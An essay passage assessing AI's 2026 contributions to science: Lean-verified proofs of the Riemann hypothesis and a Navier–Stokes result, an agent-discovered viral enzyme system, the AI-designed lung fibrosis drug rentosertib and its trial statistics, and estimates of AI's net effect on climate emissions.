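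Claude had tried the problem earlier in the year and failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a complete proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof the next day. The statement was already in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

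*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the primes. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude did most of the remaining work, including dozens of steps that astonished him.

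People contributed less of the mathematics to the Navier–Stokes result and mainly managed the research. The question was whether, under the standard equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes staff choosing the problems, giving different versions to different groups of agents, and moving agents to Navier–Stokes after they solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Staff also used another AI system to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

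People posed all of these questions, often long ago, so the results do not answer Hassabis's objection that AI cannot yet come up with a conjecture as deep as Riemann's. They do suggest caution about forecasts of what AI cannot do. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a solution around 2035.

### Why mathematics suits AI

The agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and the Lean version took another 17 hours. All 105 hours were spent developing the proof or checking it, whereas 9 of the 12 years in the previous section's illustrative drug programme were spent waiting.

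The attempts also ran in parallel, with about 10,000 agents working at once in the successful group. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours, roughly 440 years of full-time work for one person. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. OpenAI could also pursue both possible answers, with some groups trying to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others that it can break down. The work on the wrong answer used only computing power, whereas a drug company that ran two large trials in the hope that one would succeed would use up money and patients' time on the other.

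Fast checking makes it useful to run so many agents. Ten thousand agents can produce a great many wrong proofs, which someone would have to read if there were no checker. Developers can also use the checker in training, by rewarding a model whenever its proof passes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, concludes that the methods should carry over to "anything you can definitely test", which is probably too broad. Doctors can definitely test whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, but one test may take years. The speed and cost of testing also matter, so the methods should carry over more readily to software than to medicine.

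None of the systems behind these proofs is a superintelligence, so a large part of mathematics does not require one. More capable systems may still be necessary for the rest. In September, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, and the effort solved one. The question of whether P equals NP, roughly whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, is still open. However, Mowshowitz quotes a report that a prediction market put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50%.

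### From a proof to something useful

A solved problem does not always change anything outside mathematics. Engineers can still use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, because the breakdown that OpenAI's agents found needs a carefully constructed force, and no real fluid can move infinitely fast.

The disproof of the exponential time hypothesis in October has more practical promise. The hypothesis concerns how long it takes to find out whether a logical formula with *n* variables, each true or false, can be made true. Trying every setting of the variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Most computer scientists believed that for a standard class of formulas no method could do better than 2^(δ*n*), for some fixed δ above zero, and hundreds of papers assumed this. The disproof means that δ can be as small as one likes. With 100 variables, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, while 2^(0.1*n*) is about 1,000.

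These figures leave out constant factors, which could be so large that a method is useless on any formula people care about. 杨 reports that finding algorithms that deliver the speed-up and turning them into applications will take much more research. This research is also mostly thinking, so AI could do much of it quickly.

### Could AI discover all of physics?

Altman's list of benefits includes "the discovery of all of physics". AI is already contributing to the large mathematical part of theoretical physics. In October, OpenAI published a proof that quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, exists as a consistent mathematical theory in four dimensions. Physicists had used the theory for decades without such a proof. Unlike the other two results OpenAI announced that day, the proof had not been checked in Lean, so a group led by the Nobel laureate David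 Gross took on the review.

In *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, a guest post published by OpenAI, the physicist Nathaniel Craig describes working with GPT‑6 Astra on a way to define the Standard Model on a grid of points. The Standard Model covers the known elementary particles and three of the four fundamental forces. GPT‑6 Astra helped turn Craig's idea into a detailed proof.

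Both projects make an existing theory more precise. Discovering new physics also requires finding out which theory describes the world, and a proof cannot settle that. For example, the Standard Model cannot be extended to arbitrarily short distances, so OpenAI's October result deals with the simplest "grand unified theory" that contains its matter particles and force fields. The proof shows that this theory is consistent, but not whether it describes nature.

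Grand unified theories typically predict that protons decay, though extremely rarely. A tank of 50,000 tonnes of water, the size of the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan, contains about 1.7 × 10³⁴ protons. If a proton lasted 10³⁴ years on average, about 1.7 would decay each year. Physicists have watched for decades and seen no confirmed case. A superintelligence might design a more sensitive detector or notice a signal that people had missed, but it would still need a bigger tank or a longer wait to see more protons decay.

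Gravity, the force missing from the Standard Model, is harder still. Its quantum effects should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful accelerator. Several theories of quantum gravity could be mathematically sound and agree with every feasible measurement.

Einstein reached general relativity largely by reasoning about a few known facts, and a better theorist might find an equally strong theory using data that physicists already have. But most physicists accepted Einstein's theory only after astronomers measured the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. AI could plausibly work out the consequences of every theory people have proposed, and invent better ones. Establishing that it had discovered all of physics would also require knowing that no future experiment would produce a surprising result, and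 greater intelligence offers no obvious way to know that.

### Solved problems and understanding

AI has so far answered whether the Riemann hypothesis is true but not why, which mathematicians also want to know. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to turn the proof into ordinary prose passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Lean version is 17 million lines long, probably more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

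The mathematician Sophie Huiberts argues in *Community and Company* that anyone who proves a theorem takes on a duty to explain it, including which ideas are new and which are old. She thinks releasing OpenAI's manuscripts does harm because they neglect this duty, credit earlier work badly, contain errors and take the result away from an expert who might have written it up properly. Only about a third of the results OpenAI released on 6 October had a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that some of the others "could have issues", as Fortnow (2026) records in *OpenAI Math Collection*.

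Henry Yuen's experience supports part of her complaint. In 2016 he proved that when players sharing quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning them all falls at a certain rate, but he left open whether it falls exponentially. OpenAI's model settled the question, building on his paper. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes the proof is correct, but he finds the account of the model's reasoning "interesting but opaque" and expects to need time to digest it.

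OpenAI tried to share the work of explaining its 26 October release with outside experts. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes asking experts to act as "shepherds", who organize groups to study them. Two of the shepherds for the exponential time hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had helped to propose it. Their group asked OpenAI to publish all the raw data and to pay for a conference on what the result means for computer science, and the company agreed. This partly meets Huiberts's objection, but academics still have to do the explaining, and OpenAI chose the problem and the timing.

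A proof can be useful even if nobody understands it. Many theorems in number theory that assumed the Riemann hypothesis now hold without that assumption. Mathematicians can also build on a result before it has a careful exposition. Alpöge's timeline of the advances leading to his proof covers less than six weeks, from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to 16 November.

He expects mathematicians to simplify the proof massively and soon. AI may do much of that work too, but it is harder to automate than finding the proof was, because Lean can check only whether a shorter proof is valid. Readers have to judge whether it helps them understand the primes.

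## From an enzyme found by AI agents to an AI-designed drug in trials

Biology has no equivalent of Lean, so researchers have to test whether a molecule treats a disease by trying it on cells, then on animals, and finally on people. Human trials usually have three phases: Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III is meant to prove it in many patients. Two announcements from September 2026 come from opposite ends of this process. Anthropic reported that its agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. Insilico Medicine, a drug company, began a Phase III trial of a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI.

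### An enzyme system whose function nobody knows

Anthropic set up a biology group and laboratory in 2026 to look for molecular machines that nobody had described. Some of the most useful tools in biology began as such oddities. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) mentions Taq polymerase, an enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring, which became the basis of the standard method for copying DNA.

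The scientists gave Claude a single brief to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Reverse transcriptases copy RNA into DNA, and bacteria often use them to defend themselves against viruses. The agents then worked without human input for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. One agent planned and ran each task while another reviewed it. Together they collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside them, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

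An agent made the discovery during a detour, when it read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The pattern belongs to a system made up of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a short sequence. Anthropic calls such systems array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. They occur in bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria.

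In the laboratory, Anthropic's scientists confirmed that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus*, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the RNA the phage had produced 15 minutes after infection, so they probably do something. But the scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for.

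ART therefore resembles CRISPR in its layout. A CRISPR array stores guide sequences, and nearby *cas* genes make proteins that use the guides to find and cut matching DNA. ART has an array but no *cas* genes. Anthropic points out that the few known systems that share ART's features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. This makes ART worth studying, but it is not yet evidence that ART can do the same.

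The history of CRISPR suggests how long the next step can take. Biologists in Japan reported the repeats in 1987. In 2005, researchers noticed that the sequences between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which was an important clue to what the repeats did. Experiments first showed in 2007 that the system protects bacteria from viruses, and the gene-editing tool followed in 2012. Amodei treats this 25-year delay as a sign that talent was scarce, but for most of that time nobody had demonstrated what the repeats did. An AI might have spotted the match with viral DNA sooner, but only after someone had sequenced the viruses.

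Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reported that the announcement had become controversial by 8 October. Whether "Claude-led" is fair depends on which parts of the work are counted. People chose the type of enzyme and the database, reviewed the reports and did the laboratory tests. Claude ran the search and found the repeats, which its brief did not mention. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, considers the work a major advance because the AI did most of it alone, but adds that the enzyme system may turn out to have no use.

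The search also used only 215.6 million tokens, about one six-hundredth of what OpenAI's agents wrote while solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Anthropic could easily repeat it for hundreds of other enzyme families, but people would then have to test each new system in the laboratory to find out what it does.

### How AI chose a target for lung fibrosis

Insilico's drug, rentosertib, is much further along. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually replaces working lung for no known reason. About 5 million people have the disease, and median survival is two to four years after diagnosis, according to Respiratory Therapy. Two older drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the scarring but do not reverse it. US regulators approved a third drug, nerandomilast, in 2025.

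A drug's target is the molecule in the body that it acts on, usually a protein. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) explains how Insilico's program PandaOmics chose a target for IPF. The program combined molecular data from patients' tissue, such as which genes were unusually active, with maps of how proteins interact and text from papers, grant applications and trial records. Several algorithms then scored each gene, for example by how closely it was connected to genes already linked to the disease.

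The team restricted the results to kinases, a class of signalling enzymes that drugs can often block. They also filtered for new targets that a small molecule could reach, and a kinase called TNIK ranked first.

Other laboratories had already linked TNIK to several of the signalling pathways that drive scarring, and an earlier TNIK blocker had prevented a fibrosis-like change in lung cancer cells. But nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating IPF. The software contributed by bringing scattered findings together and ranking TNIK above the alternatives.

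Insilico tested the ranking method by training its models on data from before a certain date and checking whether they could predict which targets drug companies took up later. This shows that the software can anticipate the industry's interests. It is weaker evidence that the software can pick targets that will help patients, since many of the targets companies pursue turn out to be wrong.

The team used a second program, Chemistry42, to generate molecules that fit the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Each design had to form a hydrogen bond at a particular point in the pocket and place a water-repelling group in a cavity behind it. Such cavities differ more between kinases than the ATP pocket does, so a molecule that fills this one is less likely to block other enzymes.

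Chemists then made and tested the most promising designs. Molecules from the first rounds bound TNIK tightly but would have made poor drugs. Liver enzymes broke them down too fast, they interfered with enzymes that process other medicines, and they barely dissolved in water. Further rounds of design and testing led to rentosertib, which halves TNIK's activity at a concentration of 31 nanomolar.

Rentosertib blocks some other kinases at higher concentrations, including several that also promote scarring. Part of any benefit to patients may come from blocking those kinases, so the drug's success would not prove that the AI had chosen the right target.

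The animal results were encouraging but not exceptional. The researchers scarred the lungs of mice with a chemical and treated them for two weeks. The two higher doses of rentosertib reduced the scarred area by more than 75%, but lung function improved about as much as it did with nintedanib, which only slows the disease in people.

### A trial with 18 patients at each dose

Phase I tested rentosertib's safety, and how the body absorbs and clears it, in 78 healthy volunteers in New Zealand. The next trial, a Phase IIa (a small, early version of Phase II), enrolled 71 patients at 22 centres, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), an account from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial. Patients took rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither they nor the investigators knew which. Patients already taking nintedanib or pirfenidone could stay on it. The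 registry entry, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis (IPF)* (2023), lists safety as the main outcome and lung capacity as a secondary one.

The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives these figures for side effects, where an adverse event is any medical problem during treatment, whatever its cause:

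| Group | Patients | With any adverse event | With a serious adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver toxicity and diarrhoea. Seven patients had serious events at the highest dose, compared with three on placebo, which is a possible concern, though the numbers are very small. If the drug had no effect on serious events, at least seven of those ten patients would be in the highest-dose group by chance about 15% of the time. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* reports that none of the serious events at the highest dose were related to treatment.

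The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath in. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. According to the review, the smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 mL. Any increase would be remarkable in this disease, because successful drugs have only slowed the decline. In nintedanib's main trials, patients on the drug lost about 115 mL in a year, compared with 210 to 240 mL for patients on placebo.

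But the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. A rough calculation from these intervals gives a difference between the groups of about 119 mL, with an interval from roughly −10 to 250 mL. That interval includes zero, so the drug may have had no effect on lung capacity. The 60 mg group also had the best result of three dose groups, and the best of three results tends to overstate a drug's effect.

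The trial was too small by the rule of thumb that a trial needs 16/*d*² patients per group. The intervals imply that the change in lung capacity varied between patients with a standard deviation of about 180 mL. If the true difference were 119 mL, *d* would be about 0.66 and the trial would need 37 patients per group, twice as many as it had. If the true difference were half that, it would need almost 150 per group.

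The Phase III trial should be large enough to settle whether rentosertib slows the decline in lung capacity, its main outcome. It will compare the drug with placebo over 52 weeks in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. With 160 patients in each group, it could reliably detect a difference of about 57 mL if patients' results vary no more over a year than they did over 12 weeks. They probably vary more, which would raise that threshold.

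In October 2026 Bristol Myers Squibb announced the results of a Phase III trial of a competing drug, admilparant, in about 1,255 patients with IPF. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the 60 mg dose significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but the 120 mg dose missed statistical significance. Even a group of more than 400 patients can leave doubts about a dose, so a group of 18 can provide very little evidence.

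### How much time AI saved

The dates of each stage make it possible to estimate how much AI shortened the work. Kyodo News PR Wire carried a company statement that PandaOmics proposed TNIK in 2019, that Insilico settled on its candidate molecule less than 18 months later, in February 2021, and that the first volunteer received a tiny test dose that November. Registry entries give the dates of the main trials, including *A Phase 1, Evaluate the Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of INS018_055* (2021). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in Phase III on 9 September 2026. Taking the full 18 months for the first stage gives this timetable:

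| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | August 2019 – February 2021 | 18 |
| Preparing for tests in people | February – November 2021 | 9 |
| First test dose and Phase I | November 2021 – December 2022 | 13 |
| Between trials | December 2022 – June 2023 | 6 |
| Phase IIa | June 2023 – August 2024 | 14 |
| Between trials | August 2024 – September 2026 | 25 |
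| Total | | 85 |

The stage that AI shortened took 18 of the 85 months, or 21%. Chemists still had to spend part of those 18 months making the molecules and testing them in cells and mice.

The time saved depends on how long this stage would have taken without AI. *TechBio 3.0* gives the usual figure as 3 to 5 years. On that basis, AI saved 18 to 42 months, and the programme reached Phase III in 17 to 33% less time. In *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico uses a lower industry average of 2.5 to 4 years, which would make the saving 12 to 26%.

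These shares will shrink as the Phase III trial goes on. Phase IIa recruited 71 patients at 22 centres in about 11 months. At the same rate per centre, recruiting 320 patients at 47 centres would take about 23 months, and the last of them would need a year of treatment. If analysis and regulatory review took another year, rentosertib could be on sale in mid-2030, 11 years after the software proposed its target. Based on the 3-to-5-year figure, AI would then have made the whole process 1.14 to 1.32 times faster. In the section on medical progress, the illustrative drug's development became 1.29 times faster when thinking took a tenth of the time.

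A superintelligence that designed a perfect molecule on the first day would have saved at most another 18 months, unless it had also shortened the later stages, where there was plenty of time to save. The longest was the 25-month interval between Phase IIa and Phase III, in which a company typically analyses its data, plans the next trial, agrees the plan with regulators and raises money. Phase IIa itself lasted 14 months, most of it spent on recruitment, although each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks.

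Biology therefore explains less of the delay than the dates suggest, which supports Amodei's view that trials could go much faster. But speeding them up would require quicker recruitment, funding and approval, which all depend on other people. A parallel US trial, *Study Evaluating INS018_055 Administered Orally to Subjects With Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, began in February 2024 with a target of 60 patients. Insilico later cut the target to 40, and the trial was still recruiting in June 2026.

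Reports can also overstate AI's speed. According to AJMC, the researchers wrote that only 30 months passed between the start of target discovery and the end of Phase I. The registry shows that Phase I ended on 2 December 2022, at least 35 months after any date in 2019. Phase I began roughly 30 months after August 2019.

The financial savings also came mostly early in development. Insilico spent $1.8 million to reach its candidate, according to BioCentury's *Insilico’s IPF candidate links, and tests, AI-led target and compound discovery* (2021). Developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion, according to a *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* figure cited in Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026). Estimates that large usually include the cost of failed drugs, so choosing drugs that are less likely to fail would save far more than designing them cheaply.

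### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold is the best-known success of AI in biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes from the amino-acid sequence alone, with close to experimental accuracy. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as biologists had worked out in half a century. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

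Predicted protein structures help drug designers most when nobody has measured the shape of their target. In 2022, for example, Insilico used an AlphaFold prediction to look for molecules that bind CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. It found one within 30 days, after making only seven compounds. That first molecule bound its target about 2,000 times more weakly than rentosertib binds TNIK, so it was a starting point for further design.

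Knowing a target's shape helps chemists block it but doesn't show whether blocking it will help patients. Rentosertib's designers didn't need AlphaFold to predict the shape of the relevant part of TNIK, because other researchers had already measured it. The difficult questions were whether TNIK drives the disease and whether people can safely take a drug that blocks it. Researchers can't answer either question with AlphaFold, and they still need every phase of clinical trials.

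### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

AI could help more by reducing failures than by saving months. According to BIO, a US trade group, 52% of drugs that entered Phase I between 2011 and 2020 moved on to Phase II, 29% of Phase II drugs moved on to Phase III, 58% of Phase III drugs got through, and regulators approved 91% of those. Multiplying these rates gives about 8%, so roughly 13 drugs had to enter trials for each one approved.

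In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first count of clinical trial results for AI-discovered drugs, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They found a success rate of 80 to 90% in Phase I, far above the industry average, but about 40% in Phase II, close to the industry average. The Phase II figure comes from just ten drugs, four of which succeeded, and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74%.

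The difference between the phases makes sense because Phase I depends on properties such as toxicity and absorption, which companies have measured for a great many molecules, giving AI plenty of data to learn from. Phase II depends more on whether the target matters in the disease, and few targets have been confirmed in patients. Some AI companies may also have started with well-understood targets, which would improve their Phase I record even if their AI had no special skill.

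If AI-discovered drugs kept their Phase I advantage and did no better than average in later phases, about 8 would have to enter trials for each approval. With a Phase II success rate of 40%, that would fall to between 5 and 6. If better AI could choose targets so well that 80% of drugs passed Phase II, fewer than 3 would be enough. A superintelligence might therefore help medicine most by understanding disease well enough to know which proteins to block. Nobody has shown that AI can do this reliably, and doing so may require data on human disease that do not yet exist.

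The failures so far fit this pattern. BenevolentAI's eczema drug BEN-2293 proved safe in a Phase IIa trial in 2023 but worked no better than placebo. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but Bilodeau reports that the treatment never got past an early-stage trial.

REC-994 is a closer precedent for how rentosertib could fail. Recursion, an AI drug company, tested REC-994 in a trial of 62 patients with a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. Brain scans looked promising after a year, but longer follow-up did not confirm the improvement, and the company dropped the drug in 2025.

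Whether regulators have approved an AI-discovered drug depends on what counts as one. In 2020 BenevolentAI used its software to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and US regulators approved that use in 2022. The benefit came quickly because doctors already knew the drug was reasonably safe. New molecules take longer. Insilico describes its Phase III trial as the world's first for a drug driven by generative AI, the kind of AI that produces new designs. If that is right, no such drug can have completed the usual trials and won approval by December 2026.

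### More hypotheses than laboratories can test

As AI makes hypotheses easier to produce, the bottleneck in research is likely to move to later stages such as testing and checking, and untested ideas may pile up. Anthropic's enzyme search shows how quickly this could happen. The agents filed 19 reports in less than a day, but the company's scientists still do not know what the system described in one of them does.

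AI can help even when the backlog of untested ideas is growing. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month, and AI raises the number it generates from 10 a month to 30. The backlog then grows by 20 a month, and if the laboratory picks which ideas to test at random, it learns no faster than before. But if AI can identify the 10 ideas most likely to work, the same number of tests will produce more discoveries.

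Some evidence suggests that AI can do this in early research. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described Claude designing proteins to bind 15 targets with little human involvement. More than 20% of the designs worked, so a laboratory would need to test about five for each success. The success rate ranged from 90% for the easiest target to zero for the hardest, and the team had chosen mostly well-studied targets. Testing whether two proteins bind is also quicker and cheaper than running a trial in patients. For rentosertib, the first test of whether the AI had chosen well took 14 months and 71 patients, and the result was unclear.

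## Climate: emissions AI could save and emissions it causes

Electricity use by data centres, which run AI models along with much other computing, causes about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, and the amount is rising. Some supporters of AI accept these emissions because they expect AI to solve climate change. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made this argument in October 2024. Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* reports him saying that AI's "enormous needs" would swamp efforts to save energy. He expected the world to miss its climate goals anyway because it was "not organized to do it". Windows Central quotes him as saying he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

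Altman lists "fixing the climate" among AI's future triumphs, which he expects to come from "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy" (Elsayed-Ali, 2025). Unlike Altman, Schmidt also argues that this prospect justifies higher emissions in the meantime. Simon Stiell, the United Nations climate chief, rejected that reasoning at the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, saying that "claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now" (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*).

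### A balance for 2035

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *Energy and AI* (2025) that existing uses of AI could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes (1.4 gigatonnes, or Gt) in 2035 if they spread widely through industry, transport and buildings.

The IEA started from case studies and then assumed how widely each application would be adopted. Software that controls heating and ventilation can save around 10% of a building's energy. Better routes and driving save 5 to 10% of a vehicle's fuel, and fine-tuning processes in heavy industry saves 2 to 6%. For road freight, the agency assumed that 50 to 70% of fleets would adopt the technology, depending on the country. If 60% of trucks each saved 7.5% of their fuel, for example, total truck fuel use would fall by 4.5%.

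Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) give a larger estimate in *Green and intelligent*. They estimate that AI could cut emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by a total of 3.2 to 5.4 Gt of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. This unit includes other greenhouse gases as well as carbon dioxide.

Against these savings stand the emissions of data centres. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of its 2026 findings, projects about 0.35 Gt in 2035. An article by IEA staff in RiEnergia gives 0.5 Gt if AI spreads rapidly. Stern and his co-authors allow for 0.4 to 1.6 Gt. Subtracting these from the savings gives the following balance, in gigatonnes:

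| Estimate for 2035 | Saving | Data-centre emissions | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, central growth of data centres | 1.4 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| IEA, rapid growth of data centres | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Stern and colleagues, least favourable | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Stern and colleagues, most favourable | 5.4 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

In every row, AI saves more emissions than it causes, but not enough to solve climate change. Burning fuel emits about 35 Gt of carbon dioxide a year worldwide, so the IEA's net saving is roughly 3% of that. Even the larger saving would close only 36% of the gap between the three sectors' expected emissions path and an ambitious one.

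### The adoption behind the savings

The two estimates assume that people and companies adopt the technology. Stern and his co-authors rated low-carbon products on how affordable, attractive and accessible they are, using a five-step scale from dark red to dark green. They then converted each combination of ratings into a market share, based on how similar technologies had spread in the past. The model represents AI's effect as an improvement in the ratings, so the estimated emissions saving depends on judgements about how much AI would improve each product.

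The estimate for food, for example, depends heavily on these judgements. Without AI, Stern and colleagues expect substitutes to take 8 to 14% of the market for meat and dairy by 2035. If AI finds proteins with better taste and texture, the share rises to 18 to 33%. If it also makes every substitute as cheap as the original, the share reaches 27 to 50%. At the top of that range, food accounts for 3.0 of the 5.4 Gt, so more than half of the highest estimate depends on people replacing half of their meat and dairy within about ten years.

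Another 1.8 Gt comes from electricity. This assumes that AI can raise the load factor of wind and solar power, the share of their maximum output that they deliver, by up to 20%. Better forecasts let a grid use power it would otherwise have turned away, but they don't increase the amount of wind or sunlight. Most grids turn away less than a tenth of their wind and solar power, so a gain of 20% looks optimistic unless that share grows a great deal by 2035. The estimates are hard to check because the data behind them are not public.

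The IEA is more cautious about its own figure, writing that there is "currently no momentum" that could ensure such wide adoption. If savings rose in proportion to adoption, 25% of the assumed adoption would offset data-centre emissions of 0.35 Gt, and 36% would offset 0.5 Gt.

In a survey described in the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the largest obstacle to adopting AI. Many buildings also lack the sensors that the software needs, and only 43% of the world's electricity meters are smart meters. Regulators in many countries let utilities earn a fixed return on what they invest in equipment, so a utility can make more money by building a new power line than by using software to carry more power on an existing one.

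A more capable AI agent that could install and run an energy-saving system would partly make up for the missing skills. It would not change the rules on utility profits, and someone would still have to fit the sensors.

Neither estimate involves anything like a superintelligence. The IEA counts only existing applications and leaves out any breakthroughs. Stern and his co-authors assess AI "in its current format and applications", though they expect it to find better proteins and batteries. Many commercial energy-saving systems still use older kinds of machine learning, which need far less computing than the models behind the data-centre boom.

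*The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a report for campaign groups, found that most prominent claims about AI's climate benefits concern older, narrow systems, while generative AI drives the growth in energy use. It found no case in which consumer tools such as ChatGPT had produced a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. By this argument, the savings in the table do not justify most of the emissions beside them, because society could have the narrow systems without generative AI. The two are not fully separate, though, since methods developed for generative AI have also improved predictions of how materials behave, according to the IEA.

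### Effects that the balance leaves out

When efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. Self-driving cars could use over 20% less fuel per kilometre, but people may switch to them from buses and trains. If fuel use per kilometre fell by 20% and total distance rose by 25%, the saving would disappear (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). AI also helps companies find and extract oil. The IEA calculates that a $10 fall in the price of a barrel would add as much carbon dioxide as 20 million cars emit.

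Economic growth from AI could have a larger effect. The IEA's 2026 report uses economic modelling in which AI makes the world economy 1.3 to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. That would raise energy demand by 6 to 19 exajoules (EJ), compared with world consumption of about 450 EJ today. Existing AI applications could save 13.5 EJ, and data centres would use 2.5 to 6 EJ.

The IEA warns against adding these figures because some are much less certain than others. Adding them anyway gives a range from 5 EJ less energy use to almost 12 EJ more, so even the direction of the overall effect is unclear. Emissions would also depend on how much of the extra energy was clean.

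A superintelligence would make economic growth matter more for emissions. In the IEA's figures, each extra 1% of economic output brings about 0.7% more energy demand. If that relationship held for much faster growth, which is far from certain, doubling the world economy would raise energy demand by about 60%. Emissions would then depend far more on how people produced the energy than on savings of a few per cent.

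*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 82% were positive. Studies of tools designed to save energy will usually find some savings. Only 11% of the studies reviewed considered wider consequences such as rebound effects, and just 53% of those were positive.

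Estimates of the emissions themselves are also uncertain. Harvard researchers calculated that 403 large American data centres caused 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in a year, two to three times as much as earlier studies had suggested. The IEA's global figure is not necessarily too low by the same factor, since its figures for 2024 imply 0.43 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, more than the 0.31 kg implied by the Harvard result.

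### The case for betting on invention

Schmidt could reply that he was betting on AI to find a solution that nobody has yet, not on efficiency. A simple calculation supports him. If data centres emitted 0.35 Gt a year for ten years, the total would be 3.5 Gt, or about five weeks of the world's current emissions from fuel. An invention that ended fuel emissions five weeks sooner would offset that total.

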